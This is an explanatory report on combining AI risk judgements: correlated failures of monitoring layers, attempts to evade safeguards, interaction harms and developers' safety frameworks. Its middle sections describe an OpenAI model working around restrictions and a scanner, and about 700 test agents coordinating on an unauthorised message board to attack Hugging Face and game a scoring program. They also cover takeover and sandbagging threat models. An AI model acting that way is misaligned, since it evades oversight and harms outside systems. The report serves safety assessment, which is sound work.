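| Rules and one AI judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |

The two judges missed the same action nearly five times as often as independent judges would have. Among the pairs whose model versions Yang could verify, those from different companies did no better than those from the same company. Pairing a judge with the rules worked much better, probably because the rules don't depend on a language model's understanding of the action.

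Layers need to be effective as well as independent. The rules missed 53% of a separate set of actions involving cloud services, which they were not designed for. Yang also found that a layer can improve without making the system safer. An additional set of rules cut the rule layer's miss rate by a fifth, but caught nothing that any group of three judges had missed.

Researchers have not settled how much of the correlation arises because some cases are harder than others. Kohli attributes about 7% of the panel's shortfall in accuracy to difficulty. Yang's estimates for pairs of judges range from 32% to 62%, depending on the method. Alotaibi and Ahmed, who studied seven safeguards around a chatbot, found that difficulty accounted for 71% of the association among most pairs. The three studies measure difficulty in different ways, so the figures are not directly comparable.

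The cause of a shared weakness affects which fix a developer should choose. If two filters share a flaw, replacing one should help. But if some requests are hard for any filter to recognise, another filter will probably miss them too, and it may be better to restrict what the system can do, such as by denying an agent access to a database.

### When a system can try again

When there are many copies of a system or many attempts, correlation makes it less likely that at least one fails but more likely that many fail together. In the naive model that Clymer and colleagues reject, 1,000 copies each have an independent 0.001% chance of failing, so the chance that at least one fails is about 1%. If the copies all behaved identically, that chance would be only 0.001%, but any failure would involve all 1,000.

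Their alternative formula allows for the developer's response to a failed attempt. To derive it, let *s* be the probability that an attempt succeeds and *c* the probability that the developer catches it. Otherwise the attempt fails unnoticed and the system can try again. If the developer withdraws every system after catching one attempt, the probability that an attempt succeeds first is

*s* + (1 − *s* − *c*)*s* + (1 − *s* − *c*)²*s* + … = *s* / (*s* + *c*).

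For example, if an attempt succeeds 2% of the time and the developer catches it 18% of the time, the risk is 2/20, or 10%, no matter how many times the system tries. If the developer didn't respond, there would be about a 64% chance that at least one of 50 independent attempts would succeed.

The formula assumes that the chances of success and detection are the same on every attempt. But as Clymer and colleagues warn, a system may learn from a failure that nobody notices. Suppose that after one such failure the chance of success rises to 6% and the chance of detection falls to 14%. From then on, the system has a 6/20, or 30%, chance of succeeding before the developer catches it. The overall risk is 2% + 80% × 30%, or 26%, instead of 10%.

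Clymer and colleagues suggest allowing the system practice attempts before testing it. In this example, testers who did so would estimate the risk at 30%, slightly above the true figure. But their estimate could still be too low if the system would keep improving after the practice ended.

The result also depends on how the developer responds. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*, OpenAI halts a flagged process if its teams can't confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. Halting only that process is a much narrower response than withdrawing every system. If each of 20 copies had an independent 10% chance of succeeding before the developer stopped that copy, the chance that at least one succeeded would be about 88%. An attempt that takes less than half an hour could also succeed before the halt. A safety case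 that uses the formula therefore needs evidence about what the developer will shut down and how quickly.

### What evidence of independence would look like

In a safety case, multiplying the layers' failure probabilities depends on the side-claim that the layers fail independently. Reviewers can look for defeaters of this claim, such as a base model that two layers share. Bloomfield and Rushby have little doubt that a different second component makes a system more reliable, but they consider it very difficult to say by how much, and they warn against assuming independence.

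The most direct evidence of the combined risk comes from running all the layers on the same dangerous cases and counting how many get past every one. Testing the layers separately is not enough. Alotaibi and Ahmed found that estimates built from individual safeguards understated how often harmful requests got through the assembled system, wherever their data were good enough to tell. The same approach predicted that the system would refuse 60% of harmless requests, but the measured figure was 83%.

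Joint tests need many cases. If nothing gets past all the layers in *n* representative tests, assessors can be 95% confident that the combined miss rate is below about 3/*n*. To show that it is below 0.1%, they need about 3,000 dangerous cases without a joint miss. Yang's 560 cases could at best have shown a rate below about 0.5%. If the true rate were exactly 0.1%, the layers would have only a 5% chance of getting through 3,000 cases without a joint miss. A developer would then need a better system or a much larger test to prove its claim.

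Failing to find a correlation doesn't prove independence. Yang detected no correlation between the rules and the judges, but none of the four pairs met the criterion for independence that Yang had set before the final data collection. Three of the pairs had too little data to meet it even if the layers had been perfectly independent.

The developer also has to state what counts as a miss. One of Yang's judges referred 47 of the 560 actions to a human. Its miss rate was 1.4% if those referrals counted as caught and 9.8% if they counted as missed. The lower figure is justified only if a person will review the referrals and stop the dangerous actions.

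Reviewers need to know which base model, training data and supplier each layer depends on, and the developer has to repeat the joint tests when any of these changes. Such changes can happen without the developer's knowledge. In 50 of 112 batches, the supplier of one of Yang's judges used a different model version from the one requested.

Even a large joint test may not show how the layers perform against a determined attacker, who would look for requests that every layer misses. Yang's cases didn't include anyone who adapted to the safeguards. Outside testers who try to defeat the whole system can provide some evidence about this. A developer without good evidence that its layers fail independently can still base its case on its best single layer, provided it has measured that layer well under realistic conditions. For three layers that each miss 10%, the committee would then have to assume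 a combined miss rate of 10%, a hundred times the 0.1% it would get by multiplying the three rates.

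## Why are harms from interacting components hard to find and to assign?

A developer can run every layer of protection on the same dangerous cases to measure how often a known kind of harm gets through. This does little to reveal interaction harms, which arise only when two or more components act together. For example, household bleach and an ammonia-based cleaner are each safe in normal use but produce a toxic gas when mixed, and testing each product separately could not reveal this danger.

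In symbols, let *v*(X) be the probability of severe harm when a system contains component X but not Y, *v*(Y) the probability when it contains Y but not X, and *v*(X, Y) the probability when it contains both. The interaction risk is the difference

*v*(X, Y) − *v*(X) − *v*(Y).

The interaction term for two components, X and Y, is the risk they pose together minus the sum of their separate risks. It is negative if Y is a filter that blocks X's harmful outputs, and positive if X and Y are more dangerous together than their separate risks suggest. Separate tests estimate the risk of each component, but even if both risks are zero, the interaction term could be anything. Someone therefore has to look for interaction harms specifically, and then decide where in the safety case to count them, since they don't belong to any single component.

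### Too many combinations to test

A system with ten parts has 45 pairs of parts, 120 groups of three, and 1,013 combinations of two or more (2¹⁰ = 1,024 subsets, minus the eleven that contain one part or none). Testing them all at one combination a day would take almost three years. If the developer then changed one part, the testers would have to repeat the 511 tests that include it. A system with twenty parts has more than a million combinations.

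The effect of a combination may also depend on the order in which the parts act. If ten parts each act once, there are more than 3.6 million possible orders. Most combinations are presumably harmless, so assessors need a way to pick out the few that deserve attention.

### Three ways to narrow the search

Clymer and colleagues address interactions in the last of their six steps. They consider it much easier to make a safety argument about one subsystem than about a large collection. Testers can fine-tune one AI system to try to get past its safeguards, but fine-tuning a thousand systems to coordinate a takeover of a mock AI company would be hard. Clymer and colleagues suggest that developers instead identify strategies that work better for many systems than for one, estimate whether the systems could carry them out together, and predict whether they would.

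In one such strategy, many systems misbehave at once. A developer that withdraws every system after catching one attempt is then too late, because the other attempts are already under way. In the earlier example, 50 simultaneous attempts would raise the risk from 10% to about 64%. Systems that run hospitals or power grids might also jointly threaten to stop working, or many systems might pool their knowledge to design a weapon that none could design alone.

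Developers can estimate what AI systems could do together by working out how much the systems would have to communicate and how likely it is that so many forbidden messages would go unnoticed. They can also measure how the quality of the systems' dangerous research improves as their number grows from 10 to 100 to 1,000. The systems might hide their abilities in larger groups, though Clymer and colleagues expect that checking a random sample of outputs would expose extreme cases.

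Predicting collective behaviour means looking for causes that could affect many systems at once. For example, they might all be pretending to behave well. A jailbreak (a prompt that defeats a model's safety training) might make each system it affects pass it on to others. New ideas might spread in the same way and lead systems to stop obeying people. Such spread is most dangerous if affected systems seem normal for a long time before they misbehave. A developer could argue that the systems have different vulnerabilities, that it monitors and restricts their communication, or that it can quarantine systems that begin to behave badly.

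Clymer and colleagues say that their list of strategies is not comprehensive. The list also focuses on AI systems that misbehave together, so a developer who relied on it could miss a harm that arises when two parts each work as intended.

Pairwise analysis is another way to reduce the work. Assessors list a system's parts or abilities along both sides of a grid and ask what harm each pair could make possible. The abilities to find personal information and to write persuasive messages might each be harmless alone, but together they could support large-scale fraud. Wisakanto and colleagues write that risks often arise when two or more capabilities interact unexpectedly, and that apparently minor risks can amplify each other in ways that an analysis of separate components misses. They also distinguish between interactions within a system, between AI systems, and between a system and its surroundings.

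Pairwise analysis reduces 1,013 combinations to 45, but it leaves out every harm that needs three or more components. Suppose an agent can cause severe harm only if it has a task it can't complete, unlimited time and access to other agents. Any two of these conditions might be safe together. An assessor who checked every pair would then find no danger, and might wrongly take this as evidence that there was none.

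Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, developed a method that starts from control instead of combinations. She argues that many accidents happen without any part failing. One well-known example is the loss of NASA's Mars Polar Lander in 1999. The landing legs and the software both worked as designed, but investigators thought the most likely cause was that the legs produced a brief signal as they unfolded, which the software registered as a landing. The software would then have switched off the engines while the craft was still in the air.

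In Leveson's method, system-theoretic process analysis, engineers first define the losses they want to prevent and the hazardous states that could lead to them. They then draw a diagram of who or what controls each process, including the people involved, and what feedback each controller receives. For every control action, they ask whether harm could follow if the controller:

- fails to take the action when it is necessary
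- takes it when it is unsafe
- takes it too early, too late or in the wrong order
- stops it too soon or continues it for too long.

Finally, the engineers work out how each of these could happen. For instance, if a person has to approve an AI agent's request to delete a database, they would consider what happens if someone adds new records before the approval arrives. The company could lose those records even if the agent, the database and the approver had each passed separate tests.

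Engineers examine control actions one at a time, so the work grows roughly with the number of actions rather than the number of possible combinations. But the method doesn't produce probabilities, so a committee can't use its results to check a 2% limit on total risk. It also depends on the diagram, because engineers have no reason to ask whether two agents can influence each other through a route that nobody has drawn.

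### Fuel and heat in the same compartment

A Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire in mid-air over Afghanistan in September 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave led the official review of the accident, published in 2009. In a later speech, *Leadership & Culture, Principles & Professionalism, Simplicity & Safety* (2013), he said that an exposed hot pipe had ignited leaking fuel. Neither the fuel nor the pipe could have started the fire alone.

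The combination was harder to see because it built up over twenty years. Risktec's *The folly of ‘paper safety’* reports the review's finding that design flaws from 1969, 1979 and 1989 all played a crucial part. The fuel most likely came from a tank that overflowed during air-to-air refuelling. An engineer assessing one of these design changes alone could have judged it acceptable, because the danger depended on changes that other engineers had made up to twenty years earlier or would make later.

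London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance* quotes Haddon-Cave's account that the Nimrod's safety case took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, yet missed the key dangers. The people involved widely assumed that the aircraft was safe anyway, because it had flown for 30 years. But a long record without an accident is weak evidence about an interaction that needs several conditions to occur together. Fuel may just not have reached the pipe under the wrong conditions in that time.

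The interaction had been identified, but its risk was underrated. According to a reprint of the review's summary, *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod XV230*, the fire risk from the hot duct was listed as Hazard H73, and the Ministry of Defence team responsible for the aircraft wrongly rated it "Tolerable". FlightGlobal reported that the military board that first investigated the accident had also criticised an over-optimistic rating of the danger from having fuel and hot-air equipment in the same compartment. A method for finding interaction harms would therefore have solved only part of the problem, because the team also had to assess the known hazard correctly.

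Aircraft engineers can search for this kind of hazard without testing every combination. Jones and Wilson (2016), in *Guidance on the Conduct of Aircraft Zonal Hazard Analysis (ZHA)*, define a zonal hazard as an unsafe interaction between systems caused by the distance between them. Engineers go through the aircraft compartment by compartment and ask what each item could do to its neighbours. A fuel specialist and an air-conditioning specialist who might otherwise never compare reports would have to if both had equipment in the same bay.

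Software has no compartments in this sense, but programs can affect each other when they share a server, file storage or passwords. An assessor could list everything that uses each shared resource and examine those combinations first. This would still miss components that influence each other indirectly, such as two agents that take instructions from the same misled employee.

### When each step looks acceptable

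The interacting components can also be the successive actions of one AI agent. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model that could work alone for very long periods. The company's existing tests had missed some of the model's unwanted behaviour, which staff discovered only during limited, monitored use inside the company.

In one case, a user told the model to post its results only on Slack, the company's internal messaging service. The benchmark's instructions were to submit results to a public website. The model followed the benchmark's instructions and spent about an hour getting around the restrictions that should have stopped it. Earlier models had given up at this point. In a short test, the new model would also have failed to get out, and the testers might have taken this as evidence that the restrictions worked.

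Many of OpenAI's safeguards examined one action at a time, blocking forbidden actions and asking for permission before sensitive ones. This approach assumes that a series of acceptable actions has an acceptable result. In one case, the model tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to a problem, and after an automated scanner blocked its first attempt, it deliberately worked around the scanner. OpenAI commented that each step could look acceptable although nobody would have approved the outcome. Testing every sequence in advance is infeasible, because an agent that chooses among ten actions at each of 20 steps has 10²⁰ possible sequences.

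OpenAI stopped using the model, created new tests based on the failures, and trained the model to retain its instructions better during long tasks. It also introduced a monitor that checks what result the whole sequence of actions is leading to, as well as whether each action is allowed. The monitor can pause the work if the model appears to be getting around a restriction, and the user then decides whether to let it continue.

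OpenAI tested the monitor by recreating a few situations in which the model had previously misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged that those they missed were of low severity. It then restored limited access and, after several weeks, had seen no serious evasion of the safeguards. This is encouraging, but OpenAI assessed its own work and gave no detection rates. It had also designed the safeguards in response to these failures, so the test provides less evidence about new sequences.

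### Agents that were supposed to work alone

The day OpenAI published this account, its investigators found that its agents had probably attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data online. The attack happened during ExploitGym, a test of how well AI agents can exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents and intended them to work separately, but many found a way to communicate.

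METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, later examined the records with Redwood Research. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents used an unauthorised message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of them took part in the attack. Assessors checking every possible pair of the 1,200 agents would have had 719,400 pairs to examine.

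Within a few hours, more than 50 agents had joined the message board, and large groups were soon working on joint projects as well as sharing answers. One agent became an important coordinator and sent an estimated 10% of all assignments while it was active. METR looked at 30 agents chosen at random and found that nine had at some point received work that originated with this coordinator. Some agents ran experiments that could have made them fail their own tasks, because the results might help the others. METR found that the agents reached milestones that none could have reached alone.

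OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) makes the same point about pooled effort and also links the incident to unusually difficult tasks. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Many agents were trying to trick the scoring program into accepting answers to impossible tasks. METR concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scoring worked. The agents were mistaken about one of the scoring program's checks, which OpenAI had not included in its own version, so the attack did not improve their scores.

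Testing each agent separately would have meant wrongly assuming that its abilities and behaviour didn't depend on the others. The agents could do more together than any one of them could alone, and messages from one agent changed what another did. In one exchange, an agent acknowledged in its written reasoning that it shouldn't harm real systems outside the test, but went ahead after another agent posted a message telling it to go. The message board didn't affect all the agents in this way, as others refused to join the attack.

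More than two years earlier, Clymer and colleagues had described the danger of AI systems pooling their intelligence. OpenAI had also seen the specific behaviour. An agent left a note for others in May, and staff noticed activity on a message board later that month. According to OpenAI's technical report, staff who investigated an alert in late June connected it with the improvised message board but advised that there was no need to stop the test. When another alert led to a wider response in early July, the leaders in charge didn't know how significant the communication was. Their fixes erased the first message board, but testing resumed on 7 July and agents soon created another.

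So the information about the interaction was available, but it was split among people in different parts of the company. The technical report makes a similar point about computer security, where agents can combine weaknesses, passwords and permissions into a route that someone assessing each weakness separately may not notice.

However, safeguards that watch one component can sometimes catch interaction harms. A monitor that reads one agent's reasoning can detect that the agent is discussing a joint attack, even if nobody predicted the attack. OpenAI normally uses other AI models to monitor many of its agents' written reasoning, but these monitors were not running on this test. The company estimates that its current monitoring system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. This estimate benefits from hindsight, because OpenAI used what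 it learned from the incident to improve its monitoring of such behaviour.

METR's figures also have limits. Three investigators spent a total of six days at OpenAI and had more than a thousand very long records to study. They had to delegate much of the analysis to often unreliable AI agents, and their data left out a small share of the communication. OpenAI could remove confidential information from their report, though METR said the report explained any omissions important to its conclusions. METR did not examine the earlier incidents or OpenAI's response, so the account of the missed warnings comes only from OpenAI.

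### Two parts, each fully responsible

When components interact to cause harm, people want to know how much of it each one caused. One natural measure is the share of the harm that removing the component would have prevented. If X and Y cause harm only together, removing X prevents all of it, so X is responsible for 100%. The same is true of Y, so the shares add up to 200%.

The system would be 100% safer without X, and also 100% safer without Y. Both figures are correct, but it is a mistake to treat them as shares of a single total.

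The opposite can also happen. If 699 agents had attacked Hugging Face instead of 700, the result would probably have been much the same. By this measure, each agent was responsible for almost none of the harm, and adding up their shares would make it seem that the group had done hardly any.

Engineers can avoid dividing the harm by using a fault tree, a diagram that starts with the harm and works back to the events that could cause it. The tree joins causes with "and" if all of them are necessary, and with "or" if any one is enough. From the tree, engineers calculate the minimal cut sets. Each is a set of events that together cause the harm, but would not if any one of them were missing. In simplified form, a cut set for the Nimrod fire is {fuel in the compartment, exposed hot pipe}.

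Suppose a system has two minimal cut sets, {X, Y} with a probability of 0.3% and {X, Z} with a probability of 0.1%. If we ignore the small chance of both occurring, the total risk is 0.4%. X is in both sets, so it is involved in 100% of the risk, while Y is involved in 75% and Z in 25%. These figures add up to 200% because each set has two members. Reliability engineers use measures like these to decide which part to improve first, and don't expect them to add up to 100%.

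A list of cut sets records the interaction once, with every event it needs. But it contains only the routes that an engineer has put in the tree, and Wisakanto and colleagues warn that AI systems can create new routes. An ordinary fault tree also ignores the order of events, and that order mattered a great deal in the case of the long-running model.

The Hugging Face attack shows how hard it can be to decide which conditions belong in even one cut set. OpenAI's technical report attributes the attack to a rare combination of impossible tasks, models that kept working for a long time, and messages that led other models away from their goals. If the attack needed all three, each was responsible for 100% of it, and the shares add up to 300%. OpenAI also found that the models' tendency to break into computer systems during this test could be more than 100 times lower with the instructions and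 software it uses for ChatGPT, so the absence of these protections could be a fourth condition. Investigators could also count the decision to resume testing, which would raise the total again.

### An equal split is a choice

If a committee insists on shares that add up to 100%, it can use the Shapley value, a rule that Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for dividing the gains from cooperation. An assessor imagines adding the components one at a time, in every possible order, and records how much each one raises the risk when it is added. A component's share is its average increase over all the orders.

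Suppose X and Y together create a risk of 0.3% and neither creates any risk alone. If X is added first, there is no risk until Y is added, so Y gets the whole 0.3%. If Y is added first, X gets it. Averaged over the two orders, each component gets 0.15%. In the example with two cut sets, X would get 50% of the 0.4% risk, Y 37.5% and Z 12.5%.

Shapley proved that this is the only rule that meets four conditions. The shares must add up to the total, components that contribute equally must get equal shares, a component that contributes nothing must get nothing, and a component's share of two harms combined must equal the sum of its shares of each. The conditions are reasonable, but a committee doesn't have to accept them. The calculation leaves out that X may be easy to fix and Y impossible, or that the people who built Y warned everyone about the danger.

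The shares also depend on how the assessor counts components. If Y consists of two programs that must both run for the harm to occur, the assessor could list them separately. X and the two programs would then get a third each, so X's share would fall from a half to a third although the system is the same. A team could reduce its apparent responsibility by describing another team's work in more detail.

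When different companies make the components, a dispute about shares can become a dispute about who has to act. McDermid and colleagues distinguish "upstream" safety work on the AI model itself from "downstream" work, which assesses a system in the setting where people will use it. They want assessors to be able to trace risks between the two, partly so that the right people can take responsibility. If assessors can't do this, the model's developer may assume that its customers will restrict what the model can do, while a customer assumes that the developer has made the model safe to use without restrictions. Each company's safety claim may be true if the other has done its part, but the two claims together don't show that either company has.

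Investigators also need records of what the components did. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) observes that public databases of AI incidents didn't systematically collect the information needed to identify causes. Companies contributed voluntarily and usually left out sensitive material, such as an agent's written reasoning. Under a draft of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, companies would be asked to analyse the root causes of incidents, but the EU had not yet explained how.

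METR has since called for independent investigations to establish whether several copies of a model worked together and whether their behaviour came from particular training runs, as The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports. A full investigation could take weeks or months. OpenAI found in its own research that serious forms of unauthorised communication became more common during one training run, and it suspects that models learned the habit from exercises in which they were supposed to work together. If so, a feature that was safe and useful in one setting contributed to the harm in another, and an investigator who looked only at the test in July would have missed the connection.

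### An interaction risk in System A

Suppose System A includes one agent that sometimes starts work nobody asked for, and a second agent that carries out other agents' requests without checking who authorised them. Neither would cause severe harm alone. Each year, there is a 2% chance that the first agent makes a dangerous request. If it does, there is a 15% chance that the second carries it out and, say, shuts down a hospital's computers. The interaction risk is 2% × 15%, or 0.3% a year.

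The cyber misuse specialists look for people who use the system to carry out attacks, but here nobody wanted an attack. The specialists in unsanctioned action test each agent separately and find nothing new. Both groups report accurately on what they tested, but neither includes the 0.3%. System A's figures remain 0.2%, 0.9%, 0.6% and 0.4%, so it still passes every category limit.

If the specialists learn about the interaction, they have to decide where to record it. The table shows how their choice affects the result under the 1% limit in each category.

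| Where the specialists record the 0.3% | Cyber misuse | Unsanctioned action | Sum of all categories | Category limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 0.9% | 0.6% | 2.1% | Passes |
| Unsanctioned action | 0.9% | 0.9% | 2.4% | Passes |
| Cyber misuse | 1.2% | 0.6% | 2.4% | Fails |
| Half in each | 1.05% | 0.75% | 2.4% | Fails |
| All of it in both | 1.2% | 0.9% | 2.7% | Fails |
| A new category of its own | 0.9% | 0.6% | 2.4% | Passes |

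The system is equally dangerous in every row, but under the category limits, whether the committee releases it depends on where the specialists record the interaction. The total risk is the same wherever they record it, as long as they count it exactly once, so a committee that limits total risk doesn't have to decide which component to assign the interaction to.

A weighted rule can also include the interaction, but only if someone adds a term for it. System A's severity-weighted score has one term for each of the four harm categories, so changing the weights cannot account for a risk that is missing from all of them. The committee could add a term for each of the six pairs of categories, or for all eleven combinations of two or more, but specialists would have to estimate every one. Members who make a holistic judgement can consider an interaction without changing a formula, but only if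 someone has told them about it.

A limit on total risk doesn't help to find the interaction. If System A's developer reduced the risk of weight theft by 0.1 percentage points, the recorded total would fall to the committee's 2% ceiling and the system would pass both limits, even though the actual total could be as high as 2.3%.

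## How do AI developers and regulators combine risk judgements now?

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind sort dangers into a few categories, test what a model can do in each, and decide whether the safeguards are good enough for a model with those abilities. Unlike the invented release committee, they don't set a percentage limit on total risk.

The basic building block is the if-then commitment. Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) defines this as a commitment that if a model has capability X, the developer must have risk mitigations Y in place, and will delay deployment or development until they are ready. For example, if a model could guide a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction, the developer must ensure that ordinary customers can't easily get that help from it. People can support such a commitment even if they disagree about how soon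 a model will have the capability.

A developer that makes one commitment per harm category will release a model only if, for every category,

the model is below the capability limit, *or* the safeguards are sufficient.

This is a veto rule on harm categories, because very low risk in one category can't make up for inadequate safeguards in another. But within a category, a capable model can pass if somebody judges its safeguards sufficient. Two companies with identical categories and capability limits may therefore release very different models.

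### OpenAI's original rule

OpenAI began with something close to a pure veto rule. In the first version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI (2023) planned to rate each model low, medium, high or critical in four categories: cybersecurity, persuasion, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. Assessors would rate the model with and without its safeguards. Every rating with safeguards would have to be medium or lower for OpenAI to deploy the model, and high or lower for OpenAI to develop it further.

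OpenAI in effect judged a model by its worst category. It explained that abilities in different fields don't improve at the same rate, so it was safer to act when any one of them became dangerous. It set no limit on the total risk across categories, even though a model could be rated medium while more than doubling attackers' speed at key hacking tasks. OpenAI acknowledged that the categories would probably interact and that it had grouped risks partly for convenience. It also described its boundaries between risk levels as speculative.

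OpenAI counted restricting a model to trusted customers as a possible safeguard, so a model rated high without safeguards could still reach some users. Assessors would find the rating with safeguards by repeating the same tests on the protected model. If the model refused to answer the test questions, its rating would fall, even if a determined user could get around the refusals.

### What changed in 2025

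By April 2025 OpenAI considered this way of testing safeguards flawed. Under the second version of its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), an internal Safety Advisory Group decides whether a model has reached a "High" or "Critical" capability level. If it has, the group then separately judges whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. OpenAI defines severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

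OpenAI classes a model's biological capability as High if it gives novices meaningful help to create a known threat, and as Critical if, for instance, it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new one. Both High and Critical models need sufficient safeguards before deployment, and Critical models also need them during development. OpenAI also committed to halting further development of a Critical model until it had specified what safeguards would meet a Critical standard.

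Both judgements leave room for discretion. OpenAI sets in advance the test scores that would indicate a High or Critical model, but the group also makes a "holistic judgment" of all the evidence, including how sound the tests are. When it considers the safeguards, it can ask for more evidence or recommend deployment, restrictions or better safeguards.

OpenAI doesn't say how small a risk must be to count as sufficiently minimised. In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, the blogger ailabwatch found the new version clearer about how tests and safeguards fit together, but thought it wasn't much of a commitment without a stated level of assurance. One advisory group might accept a 0.5% yearly risk of biological misuse and another only 0.05%, and both could claim to have followed the rule.

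The same level also leads to different requirements in different categories. For High biological capability, OpenAI requires security controls and safeguards against misuse. For High cyber capability, it also requires protection against a misaligned model before large-scale use inside the company. For High capability in AI self-improvement, which means speeding up AI research, it lists only security controls. A table of "High" ratings therefore doesn't show how many safeguards a model needs.

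OpenAI redrew its categories too. It now tracks a danger only if the danger is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. It dropped persuasion and moved nuclear and radiological threats to a list of research topics. It also split model autonomy, tracking AI self-improvement but making the ability to survive and replicate a research topic. Under a veto rule, each category the developer removes gives a model one fewer way to fail. The measurability requirement is especially important because a serious danger that nobody can yet measure has no capability limit for a model to cross.

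Some research topics still affect the judgement. If a model might deliberately underperform on tests, OpenAI commits to working around this or assuming a cautious upper bound on the model's ability. OpenAI also recognised one important interaction between two capabilities. A model that has strong cyber skills and can work alone for long periods might escape its sandbox or its monitors, and OpenAI could then lose its ability to track and limit all the other risks. OpenAI therefore requires a separate report on safeguards against misalignment, so somebody at least has to consider the two capabilities together.

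OpenAI removed the low and medium levels from the new version of its Preparedness Framework, saying they had played no part in its procedures. A critic replied in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that the levels had helped people think about how models differ. Two models below High now get the same result, even if one is far more dangerous.

### When a competitor's model changes the limit

OpenAI may lower its requirements if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm this rigorously and judge that the change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

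The reasoning is that a safeguard achieves less if attackers can get the same help elsewhere. Suppose the world already faces a 1% yearly risk of a severe biological attack because of a competitor's model, and releasing another model would raise that to 1.1%. A committee that caps total risk at 1% would reject the new model. One that considers only the increase might accept the extra 0.1 percentage points. But if ten developers reasoned this way and each added 0.1 points, the total risk would double to 2%, even though no single increase had seemed meaningful.

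OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group can't block a release by itself. The chief executive, or a chosen delegate, makes the final decision and can do so without the group. The board can reverse that decision. These powers have hardly changed since 2023.

### Each risk and the overall risk in the EU Code

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its chapter on safety and security applies to the most capable models. Developers that sign up may proceed only if they judge that each systemic risk they have identified is acceptable and that the overall systemic risk is acceptable too.

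The invented committee's two limits have the same structure. System A would fail on overall risk and System B on biological misuse. But the Code sets no numerical limits like the committee's 1% and 2%. Each company chooses and must justify its own criteria, so it might set a numerical ceiling on overall risk or only argue in writing that the combination is acceptable.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, is the company's public summary of how it meets the Code. It also covers California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, which requires developers to publish their safety frameworks but doesn't set an acceptable level of risk. When OpenAI announced the document, it said the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach (OpenAI, 2026).

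OpenAI's newer document covers risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage from a single incident, a threshold far below the "severe harm" of the Preparedness Framework. It assesses four categories: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. The harmful manipulation category partly restores persuasion, which OpenAI dropped from the Preparedness Framework in 2025.

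OpenAI sorts capabilities into three tiers. For cyber and biological threats, the upper two closely match High and Critical. OpenAI calls most of its tiers for loss of control exploratory. The fourth category, harmful manipulation, has no tiers and therefore no capability limit. OpenAI thinks developers can often address harmful manipulation better by monitoring a model after release than by testing it beforehand.

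OpenAI commits not to deploy a model whose residual risk exceeds acceptable levels unless it adds safeguards that reduce the risk enough. It also adds safety margins. For example, it has treated models as having crossed a limit when it had no direct evidence of this but couldn't rule it out. This is a sensible response to uncertainty about one risk category, but it doesn't show how to combine uncertain judgements about several. The public summary includes no separate test for overall risk, though the full framework may have one.

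### Google DeepMind and Anthropic

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (September 2025 version) is also based on capability limits, which the company calls critical capability levels. At these levels, a model could pose a risk of severe harm without further safeguards. When a model reaches one, staff write a safety case for it, and an internal governance body must find each of these safety cases adequate before general release. A single inadequate safety case therefore blocks release, but adequacy is a matter of judgement. The company also promised to decide explicitly whether risks were acceptable, but it set no numerical limit on the total risk.

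Anthropic has moved further from a veto rule. Earlier versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy set required safeguards for each capability limit, and Anthropic promised to pause if it couldn't provide them. Version 3, which took effect in February 2026, dropped that promise, and Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. The result of a failed safeguard may now depend on what other companies do, as with OpenAI's clause about less careful developers.

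Anthropic has replaced the old promise with Risk Reports. Each report discusses a model's capabilities, the ways it might cause harm and its safeguards together, and gives an overall judgement of risk. This format handles interactions between components better than a list of separate limits, because it requires an explanation of how the components affect one another. But no predefined result would oblige the company to stop.

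Anthropic's assessment of Claude Opus 5.5, which it released in September 2026, contains separate findings on capability limits and an overall rating of "low" for the risk from misalignment. That rating covers the various ways a misaligned model could cause harm, but not deliberate misuse. A committee couldn't use it to check whether total risk is within a limit, because it leaves out other categories of risk and "low" doesn't correspond to a particular probability.

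### Astra's Critical rating

OpenAI had to apply the most demanding part of its rule in August 2026. It announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it couldn't rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, a model still in development. A model reaches that level if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected, important systems without human help.

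The 2025 framework called for a halt to further development until OpenAI had specified safeguards that met a Critical standard. OpenAI paused only the internal work with Astra that didn't yet meet its strengthened security requirements. Other work continued, with isolated test environments, restricted network access and monitoring of all Astra agents. Eleven days later, OpenAI said a significant number of Astra tasks remained paused. It had also paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks and was still holding back its largest planned training run.

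It is debatable whether this was the halt the framework required. If the new requirements counted as the missing Critical standard, work that met them could go ahead. But OpenAI had expected to revise the framework before any model became Critical, and in its August announcement it still described the revision as future work. A company that writes a veto rule without saying what would satisfy it has to settle that question under pressure, with an expensive model already in development.

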